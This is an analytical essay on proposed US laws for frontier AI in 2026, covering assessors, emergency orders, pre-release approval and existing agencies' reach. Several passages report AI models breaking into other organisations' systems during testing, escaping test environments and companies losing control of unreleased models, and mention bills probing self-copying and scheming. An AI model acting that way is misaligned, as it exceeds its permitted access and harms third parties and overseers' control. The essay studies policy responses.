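Each year, an outside auditor checks whether a large developer has done what its own framework promises. The audit can expose a broken promise, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

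The sponsors require more of the very large developers, which must hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their framework and actual practice are good enough. The assessor can see unredacted records and interview staff, and it sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften the findings first. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the assessor must report again within a week of reaching that conclusion.

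The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The middle position rests on the premise that regulators cannot yet answer this kind of question, and the bill leaves it to private firms. The bill's defenders can reply that several competing assessors will learn faster than one agency, and that the government can revoke an assessor's licence if its methods become obsolete. This is plausible only if there are enough qualified assessors. The sponsors evidently had doubts, since they told the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the market's capacity and its independence from the AI industry.

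Developers choose and hire their own assessors, which makes independence a problem. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules, and an assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified proves inadequate. But the bill also shields licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the injured person proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That immunity may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

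The bill also sets no express penalty for a developer that rejects an assessor's advice. The developer must say what it will do, and any unfavourable opinion stands. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in objecting to any arrangement in which companies set their own standards. They wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal rules, and asked for independent evaluations before models are used, including inside the company.

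The objection has force because, if a developer can lawfully publish a poor plan, disclosure mainly helps those who can act on it, such as customers, investors and legislators. But the letter leaves the binding standards for someone else to write, and people favour disclosure first because those standards are hard to write.

### The emergency order

The government's strongest power under the FRONTIER Act would be the Secretary of Commerce's authority to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that is present or impending. This authority would cover every tier of developer and extend to training and internal use, so the Secretary could act before a model is released. An assessor that discovers such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

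The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest, which could leave the Secretary only five days to issue a final order if both sides use all their time. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.

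Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also cover altered versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs. This scope is sensible, but an order to the developer does little about published weights that strangers have already downloaded, because the developer can switch off only the copies on its own servers. The bill requires a report no later than the moment of release, with no waiting period, so the government might learn that weights were being published only when it was too late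 to reverse the release.

The emergency power also depends on officials recognising an emergency, and people who cannot define a safe model may struggle to identify one that is about to cause a disaster. Some emergencies would be clear enough, such as a theft of weights or a model that has escaped its developer's control, but a hidden ability to help make a weapon would be much harder to establish in time.

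The section would also restrain the government, because it would become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration already using other statutes for that purpose would have to switch to this procedure. By contrast, according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

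### Preemption and the revised bill

The July bill would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. It would also have barred states from requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, where the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk, even if a state thought the federal duties too weak. States could still have regulated the use of AI, protected children and enforced general laws.

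ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill let members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence, but it gave no reporting route to an employee who knew that the company was ignoring its framework but had seen no incident.

According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill on 19 November, with the text to follow. Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December the bill no longer preempted stronger state laws. Federal duties would become a minimum, so California or New York could keep or write stricter rules. Developers would then face several reporting systems, the patchwork that preemption was supposed to prevent. The revised bill kept the outside verifiers but, unlike the rival SAFE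 AI Act, still set no binding federal safety standards.

The revision met the September coalition's demand on state law but not its main demand, for standards set by the government. It also weakened the bill politically, at least for the time being, because Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version. Trahan said the two were still talking. A bill that leaves state laws in place would also have to get past a president who has told the Attorney General to challenge them.

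### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and *Politico* published it on 16 October 2026. The draft would also have allowed the government to block a model, but only after persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

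The two bills use a similar standard of danger but differ on who must act first. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary halt the model and argue the case afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the model stay in use while the government made its case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was, and saw the company's business interests outweighing its stated concerns about safety.

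There is a case for involving a judge. An official who can shut down a company's main product on a preliminary finding could misuse that power against a firm the administration dislikes, and the FRONTIER Act would keep most challenges out of court for up to 45 days. Having a judge review the order within days of its taking effect would guard against abuse without making the government wait during an emergency. Anthropic's reply to its critics dealt instead with the wording on state laws, which the company called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

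## The case for approval before release

Anthropic's draft bill would have required the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Supporters of approval instead want the burden to fall on the developer, who would have to persuade a regulator before releasing one.

The choice between current law and an approval law matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If tests neither reveal a serious danger nor rule one out, a developer can release the model under current law but could not under an approval law. Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive, so the burden of proof would largely determine which models reach the market.

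### The burden-of-proof argument

The argument for approval has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful models can gravely harm people who never chose to use them.
2. The developer knows more about a model than its buyers or the government do.
3. Some of the harm would be irreversible, or would spread before a recall could stop it.
4. When other products have these features, American law makes the manufacturer show that they are safe before selling them.
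5. AI developers should therefore have to show that their models are safe before releasing them.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed other organisations' systems without permission (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites. The owners of those systems were not customers and had not agreed to anything. The incidents are good evidence that models can harm strangers, but much weaker evidence that the harm will be grave. President Trump, who called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" that month, denies that it will be. Perault and the Cato Institute object that the harm comes from whoever misuses the tool. That is harder to maintain when a model breaks into a stranger's system while its own developer is testing it.

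Few people dispute that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. ARI and its co-signatories told senators that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Supporters of disclosure would close this gap with reports and audits. Supporters of approval reply that a report can only include what the developer chose to investigate. A company that needs approval must run tests it might otherwise skip. Knowledge inside a company also doesn't always reach the people who make decisions. According to Lau and colleagues, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

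Whether a recall would come too late depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer cannot recall published weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes, much faster than a carmaker can retrieve its cars, but withdrawal won't undo an attack that has already happened. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore strongest for published weights and for harms that happen all at once. It is weaker for a hosted chatbot that gives bad advice to one person at a time, because the developer can fix the chatbot once complaints come in.

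The claim about American law is the easiest to attack. Drugs, aircraft and reactors need prior approval, but cars do not, though they kill pedestrians as well as their owners. Most food needs no approval either, so the popular complaint that a sandwich faces more regulation than an AI model does little to support the claim. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI is similar enough to drugs for the FDA's methods to suit it. A supporter of approval could give up the general claim and argue only that Congress was right about drugs and aircraft, and that frontier models are more like those products than like cars. This is probably the better argument anyway, because the value of a precedent depends on the reasons for it.

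The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a developer could show a model to be safe if the law required it. If nobody can design a test that a safe model would pass, a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the assumption for now because they think the science is too immature. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of private auditors, calls the most powerful models "mysterious" and says that testers cannot tell when they have tested enough. Supporters of approval can answer that it has never required proof of harmlessness. The FDA, for example, approves cancer drugs with severe side effects when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

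Rough arithmetic helps explain why the two sides disagree so much. Suppose a 45-day delay for testing costs a model's developer and customers $500 million. If the harm at stake is $1 billion, the testing is worth the money only if it has at least an even chance of preventing that harm. If the harm is $1 trillion, a one in 2,000 chance is enough. That is why supporters talk mostly about catastrophes and would require approval only for the most powerful models. But nobody can measure a one in 2,000 chance for an event that has never happened, so whether the testing is worthwhile depends heavily on judgement.

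Another argument for an approval law is that it would bind every developer at once, so a cautious company would lose less ground to a reckless one and would need no agreement with its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea but made no similar commitment. Four subscribers then brought a proposed class action accusing the companies of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Opponents can point out that OpenAI showed restraint without an approval law, although it did so after its agents had already reached government websites. Lau and colleagues report that the company paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra,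 its newest model, because of safety concerns.

### Earlier proposals

Proposals to require approval before release predate ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits would be inadequate to regulate complex algorithms. He proposed a new federal agency with the power to classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, keep some off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on use. Tutt sketched a scale of complexity that ran from programs whose behaviour anyone can predict to programs that can improve themselves. Self-improving programs seemed like science fiction at the time, and Tutt's main concern was with algorithms whose behaviour their makers could not explain.

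A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the heads of AI companies began asking for something similar. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included a licensing system. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval, also lists Amodei, Gary Marcus and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, among the idea's supporters.

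The enthusiasm for licensing did not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recalls OpenAI's open support for licensing, then describes a federal government worried about overregulation and hostile to state laws on frontier AI. It finds an emerging consensus on a milder duty to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Critics of licensing had suspected the companies of wanting a rule to keep smaller rivals out.

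The AI Now Institute, which distrusts AI companies, studied the FDA in 2024 and found reasons to take pre-market approval seriously. It argued that some AI companies had grown so large that a fine from an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission was "little more than a budget line". Denying a company access to the market threatens the revenue it would use to pay such a fine.

AI Now also examined when in a product's life the law should require a check. Drug regulation starts when a company markets a drug. Marketing is speech, so an AI law built the same way might conflict with the First Amendment, and AI Now thought a check on sale might be preferable. But a check on sale would miss developers that give their model weights away, so a statute would need to cover any kind of release. AI Now also warned that a court might strike down even a clearly written statute if it gave an agency too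 much of Congress's lawmaking power.

### The steps in *Certified Safe*

Most people who call for "an FDA for AI" say little about what a developer would file or when. *Certified Safe* fills in these details, borrowing mainly from the FAA's certification of new types of aircraft. The proposed process would apply to any model that a company planned to train with more than some large amount of computation.

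| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a training timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and agreed safety and security measures | Verifies the measures and decides whether to grant a Training Authorization |
| During training | A certification plan, which sets out experiments to meet each requirement | Monitors the training and specifies the requirements for legal deployment, called the Certification Basis |
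| After training | Results of the experiments | Verifies the results and checks them against each requirement. If the model meets them all, issues a deployment card and instructions for continued safety |
| After release | Continuing safety and security measures | Holds the developer to the conditions on the card |

The developer and the regulator work out the Certification Basis and the plan together, which is the most distinctive part of the scheme. Suppose one requirement is that the model give a beginner no substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The developer might propose a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks, some with the model and others with only a search engine. The regulator would need to settle in advance how large a difference between the groups counts as a failure. Agreeing on the test and the threshold beforehand would prevent the developer from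 choosing a favorable test after seeing the results, and the regulator from tightening the standard at the last minute.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. *Certified Safe* suggests using them to see how predictable and manageable progress is. If a model's capabilities far exceed what was forecast, the checkpoints give warning while there is still time to tighten security.

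Starting before training makes the scheme much more intrusive than an ordinary product approval, but it also covers risks that a check at release would miss. An unreleased model can be stolen, and a company can use one internally without ever selling it. The 2026 incidents support starting early, because several of them involved models that were undergoing tests. A law that only required more testing before release might have added to the risk. The Training Authorization could have required the developer to show beforehand that its test environments were sealed off from the internet.

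*Certified Safe* gives four reasons to think approval suits frontier AI. Developers build their models in much the same sequence, so a regulator can add checks at existing stages. Few companies can afford to train such models, so there would be few applications. Approval also makes companies reveal what they know, and checks throughout development protect models against theft. These are good reasons to think a regulator could run the process, but they do not show that the experiments would detect a dangerous model.

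The aviation record it cites is impressive, with two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 and more than ten million flights a year. But the death count somewhat overstates the success of certification because it excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people on planes whose design the FAA had approved. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also deserve some of the credit for the low number. An aircraft design takes years to certify and then sells for decades, while AI developers replace their leading models within months.

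*Certified Safe* acknowledges several difficulties. A company might secretly use an uncertified model, a computation threshold might catch harmless models, and paperwork might slow American developers. The two hardest problems are writing a complete list of requirements and devising reliable experiments for each. A regulator would need both to judge applications, so the paper urges officials and researchers to start on them at once, and to develop ways of tracking large-scale computation, well before any approval law takes effect.

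### From testing bills to a licensing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models and would fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers would have to meet safety criteria before putting a model on the market. Testers would probe it for weaknesses and examine its training data and weights.

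The bill's text, as reproduced on congress.wiki, also calls for a plan that would use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The plan would cover, among other things, whether models could copy themselves, scheme against their operators or automate AI development. The senators had borrowed the idea of gathering evidence before writing detailed rules, but they would have required developers to take part in the testing while Congress decided. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee.

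A year later, the incidents had made senators more eager to act, but they still had not passed a bill. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. One bill would have required access to a model for 45 days before its release, compared with up to 30 days under the voluntary arrangement Trump set up in June. Requiring access is a weaker measure than requiring approval, because a developer can still release a model after testing reveals problems unless the statute also gives the government power to refuse. Even so, 45 days might be enough for software companies to repair weaknesses that a new model could exploit.

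That month the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was also negotiating an AI bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have had to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests. Their plan would have let developers release a model unless an official intervened, so officials would still have had to justify blocking it.

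### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy came close to stating the burden-of-proof argument by saying that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs said that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out of test environments.

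According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, whether publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act relies on the judgement of private assessors instead of binding standards. Covering internal use is important because a company can use its most capable model for its own research months before any customer sees it.

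The SAFE draft falls somewhere between notification and approval. As with the older product laws, the distinction depends on what happens when the government does nothing. Under the draft, developers would have to meet the standards whether or not the Secretary acted, but a doubtful model could be released if an overworked Secretary failed to block it.

The draft's most novel provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could instead apply to the inputs used to build a model, including computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without people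 directing the work.

No drug or aircraft law has an equivalent to this provision, since a new drug does not help invent the next one. The provision addresses a weakness in approving models one by one. Each model might pass its tests while the interval between models shrank until the regulator could no longer keep up. Limits on inputs would be much easier to enforce than limits on capability, because an inspector can count chips and computing hours, while measuring capability would require an agreed scale. The provision's effect would also depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject a lenient limit that a company proposed for itself.

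Most of the draft bill's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until July 2028, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The sponsors probably could not shorten it much, because the government would first have to write standards and hire people able to apply them.

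### The MONITOR Act

In September, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He also called for independent monitors inside AI companies. On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service.

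The bill is the clearest example of approval regulation now before Congress. It would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Under the bill, as under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations would evaluate models, while the SAFE draft gives that work to government staff.

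Private and government assessment both have advantages. The Washington Examiner article argues that a licensed private sector would attract money and talent to a science of testing that barely exists. It says the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessors could cover so few companies faster and more independently than an audit industry built from nothing. Government assessment seems the better choice for a decision as consequential as a veto, at least while the number of companies stays small, because a private assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to approve.

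Either way, the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. A shortage would delay releases under the MONITOR Act, and the waiting companies would press the regulator to hurry. Under the SAFE draft, it could leave dangerous models unexamined.

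None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, but the SAFE draft has only one Republican supporter, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

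## Which federal agencies can reach a general-purpose model

Until Congress passes one of these bills, any federal safety duty on a general-purpose model has to come from a statute that Congress wrote for other products. Five agencies enforce the statutes most likely to apply. The FDA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the FAA can regulate particular products that contain a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a developer that sells a model for general use, but no developer has to show the FTC a model before releasing it.

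### The FDA and the definition of a device

The FDA's device rules apply to software that is a medical device, which the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, treatment or prevention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), all device makers must follow general rules on registration, quality and injury reporting. Most AI devices so far have posed moderate risk, so their makers have generally also needed clearance before selling them.

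The FDA looks at each function of a program separately. Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), oversight depends on what the software does, regardless of the phone or computer it runs on, and one product can combine regulated and unregulated functions. So the FDA could, in principle, regulate a chatbot's medical answers without regulating its other answers. But it would first have to show that the developer intended the chatbot to give medical answers.

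In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a device. Slides from the FDA list five kinds of software that the 21st Century Cures Act excluded: administrative software for health facilities, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and have nothing to do with disease, electronic patient records, programs that store or display data, and some clinical decision support. Decision-support software helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, sets out the four conditions that such software must meet to escape regulation:

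- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
- it works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

A general-purpose model would often fail these conditions. The FDA counts an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a model that assesses a picture of a rash falls outside the exclusion. The FDA also recommends telling doctors what data the software relied on and how the maker validated it. This is fairly easy for a tool that matches a patient's record to a published guideline, but a model trained on much of the internet has trouble showing where an answer came from.

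The exclusion is also limited to software for professionals. The FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, which would seem to bring many health chatbots under its authority. In practice the agency leaves much of this software alone through "enforcement discretion", meaning it could apply the law but doesn't intend to. Its examples include programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. According to the FDA's *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply*, the discretion generally extends to software that helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting a specific treatment.

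The FDA relaxed its approach further in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on decision support and on general wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They thought it unusual for the FDA to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment. One change lets a doctor's tool recommend a single option without the FDA enforcing the device rules, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The wellness guidance kept the policy of not regulating low-risk products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*.

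Makary put the policy more broadly on television. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA* quotes him as saying that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could offer it without FDA regulation, as long as they did not market it as medical-grade. The statute has not changed, and guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else, although a chatbot developer could easily read Makary's remark as permission. By August the agency had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, and a future commissioner could start enforcing the device rules without waiting for Congress.

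### The model inside a medical device

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. The definition of a device includes components, and a model might count as one, but the FDA's quality rules exempt firms that only make components for other companies' devices.

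This arrangement works well enough for a screw, which stays the same after the device maker buys it, but a developer may change a model after the device maker has started using it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how device makers could detect changes to a third-party model that affect safety. Contracts and technical controls might help, but a small medical company has little bargaining power with a frontier developer. Developers also differ in how much they disclose about their training data and testing (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

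The FDA's proposed remedy is a "master file" of confidential information about a model, which the developer would have no legal duty to submit. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. This could spare the FDA from repeatedly asking the same questions about one model.

The discussion paper is also some way from becoming policy. On the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to adopt these ideas. Covington notes that an earlier FDA paper on AI devices, from 2019, led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years later. The new paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in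 medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health providers and device firms among the commenters.

The FDA has been especially cautious about mental health. In November 2025, its digital health advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating major depression. RAPS reports that they hesitated to recommend it for children, or for people at risk of suicide, without a clinician's oversight. They also worried about a version sold without a prescription. By late September 2026, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker run by the maker of a mental health app, Moen (2026) found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. People who talk to a chatbot about depression are therefore using products that the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

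Generative AI can pass FDA device review when the product is narrow. On 10 June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Two weeks later the company UpDoc announced that it had held a clearance since December 2025. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc describes its product as the first cleared device to put large language models in direct contact with patients. Clinicians use it to assign particular care tasks to AI agents, so the FDA has a defined purpose to test.

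The FDA's capacity is in some doubt. In 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it promised to spare device reviewers. Congress has since required the FDA to report on whether it needs more legal authority to monitor AI devices after hospitals and patients start using them.

### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

In January 2026, OpenAI came close to selling a general-purpose assistant as a medical product. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, ask about test results and prepare for appointments, but stated that the service "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

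The law students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer should not settle the matter. The FDA can infer intended use from a product's design, the circumstances of its distribution, and what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and estimates that more than 230 million do so each week. Martin and Peile treat the absence of safeguards against self-diagnosis as a design choice, and therefore as evidence of intent.

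OpenAI's own announcement contains stronger evidence of intent. The company worked with more than 260 physicians on questions including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". It also tests whether the model refers people for care when it should. Because OpenAI trains the model to judge how soon someone needs a doctor, it will have some difficulty arguing that it never intended the model to give medical advice.

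Inferring intent from customers' behaviour would cover too many products, because people also take their symptoms to search engines and to ordinary ChatGPT. If a company's knowledge of such use were enough to make its product a device, the FDA would have to regulate most of the ways people look things up. The case for treating ChatGPT Health as a device is stronger because OpenAI built and named it for health. But if the FDA regulated only that service, OpenAI could close it and answer the same questions in the main chat, where users would lose the health service's extra privacy protections.

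The FDA has so far avoided the question. Covington points out that the August paper does not explain when generative AI software counts as a device. If the agency decided to regulate ChatGPT Health and OpenAI sued, a court would interpret the statute without deferring to the agency.

### Toys and other consumer products

The CPSC has authority over "consumer products", which the Consumer Product Safety Act defines as articles, or component parts of them, that a company produces or distributes for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The Act excludes products that other laws cover, such as medical devices, cars and aircraft.

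Software inside a heater or a toy is fairly clearly part of an "article" under the Consumer Product Safety Act, but it is much less clear that a chatbot on a website is an article, since the word usually means a physical thing. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things, not digital data. That decision does not bind anyone interpreting the Consumer Product Safety Act, but a chatbot developer would cite it.

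When the Act covers a product, its manufacturer, importer or seller generally has 24 hours to tell the CPSC about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or about an unreasonable risk of serious injury. After a hearing, the agency can order the company to stop selling the product and to repair it, replace it or refund the price.

The federal toy standard requires laboratory tests for hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and toxic materials, but these tests have little to do with what a toy says. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG tested a talking bear named Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, and got it to explain where to find knives and how to light a match. OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access to its models and the toymaker temporarily suspended sales, both without an order from the CPSC.

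Three Democratic senators asked the CPSC in January 2026 to protect children from AI toys (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*). Acting Chairman Peter Feldman replied in February and gave the toy industry much the same answer in a speech three days later (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He considers the CPSC's authority sufficient for physical injuries from AI toys, and reminded manufacturers that they must report such injuries. But he said the agency "is not a content regulator" and would not evaluate psychological harm, or physical harm that did not come from a toy's "physical characteristics or operation".

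This reading of the Act is defensible but probably not the only one. The Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and a severe mental illness could arguably qualify. The word "operation" also arguably covers what a talking bear says. If the bear talks a child into lighting a match and the child gets burned, the injury is physical. The CPSC could treat the bear's speech as a defect, but Feldman's remarks suggest that it would not.

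Feldman had seen no evidence that AI in toys had injured any children, but injury records are a poor guide to a new product's safety, and they omit psychological harm. In the meantime, Feldman wants industry to write the standards. The Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) describes one state's attempt to fill the gap with a bill that was still pending in March.

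The CPSC is also short of leaders. President Trump removed three of its five commissioners in 2025, and another resigned that summer, leaving only Feldman. The agency can still enforce the law against ordinary hazards, and Feldman counted a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025. It has concentrated on unsafe imports, particularly from China.

### Cars and aircraft

NHTSA regulates motor vehicles and "motor vehicle equipment", which includes any system, part or component of a vehicle as the manufacturer built it. Since 2016, NHTSA has interpreted this to cover software. Tesla, for example, has put Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, into its cars. If Grok distracted drivers and this caused crashes, Tesla would have to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that this was a safety defect, and then fix it free of charge.

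Recalls suit software fairly well. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because of their driver-assistance system and sent most owners the fix over the internet. NHTSA also requires makers of automated driving systems to report certain crashes, so it learns of some failures before anyone has established a defect.

NHTSA can do much less about a chatbot on a driver's phone than about the same chatbot built into the car. It treats a separately sold product as a vehicle accessory only if a substantial part of the product's expected use relates to operating or maintaining vehicles and its main users are ordinary vehicle users. A general-purpose assistant plainly fails that test, even though some people will ask it how to repair their brakes. Even for a built-in chatbot, NHTSA is concerned only with dangers from the vehicle, so bad medical advice from Grok in a Tesla would not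 be a vehicle defect. The agency also lost staff in the federal cutbacks of 2025.

The FAA's power is stronger because it approves aircraft designs in advance. Its authority also extends to "appliances", which its statute defines to include equipment "capable of being used" to operate or control an aircraft in flight. A court would be unlikely to apply this definition to a model in a data centre, because the examples it gives include parachutes, radios and other mechanisms attached to the aircraft, although the quoted words alone might cover any model able to fly a plane. CSET found that the agency is limited more by its expertise than by its legal power. An aircraft manufacturer that wanted a language model in the cockpit would have to persuade the FAA that the installed system was safe, but the model's developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

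### The Federal Trade Commission

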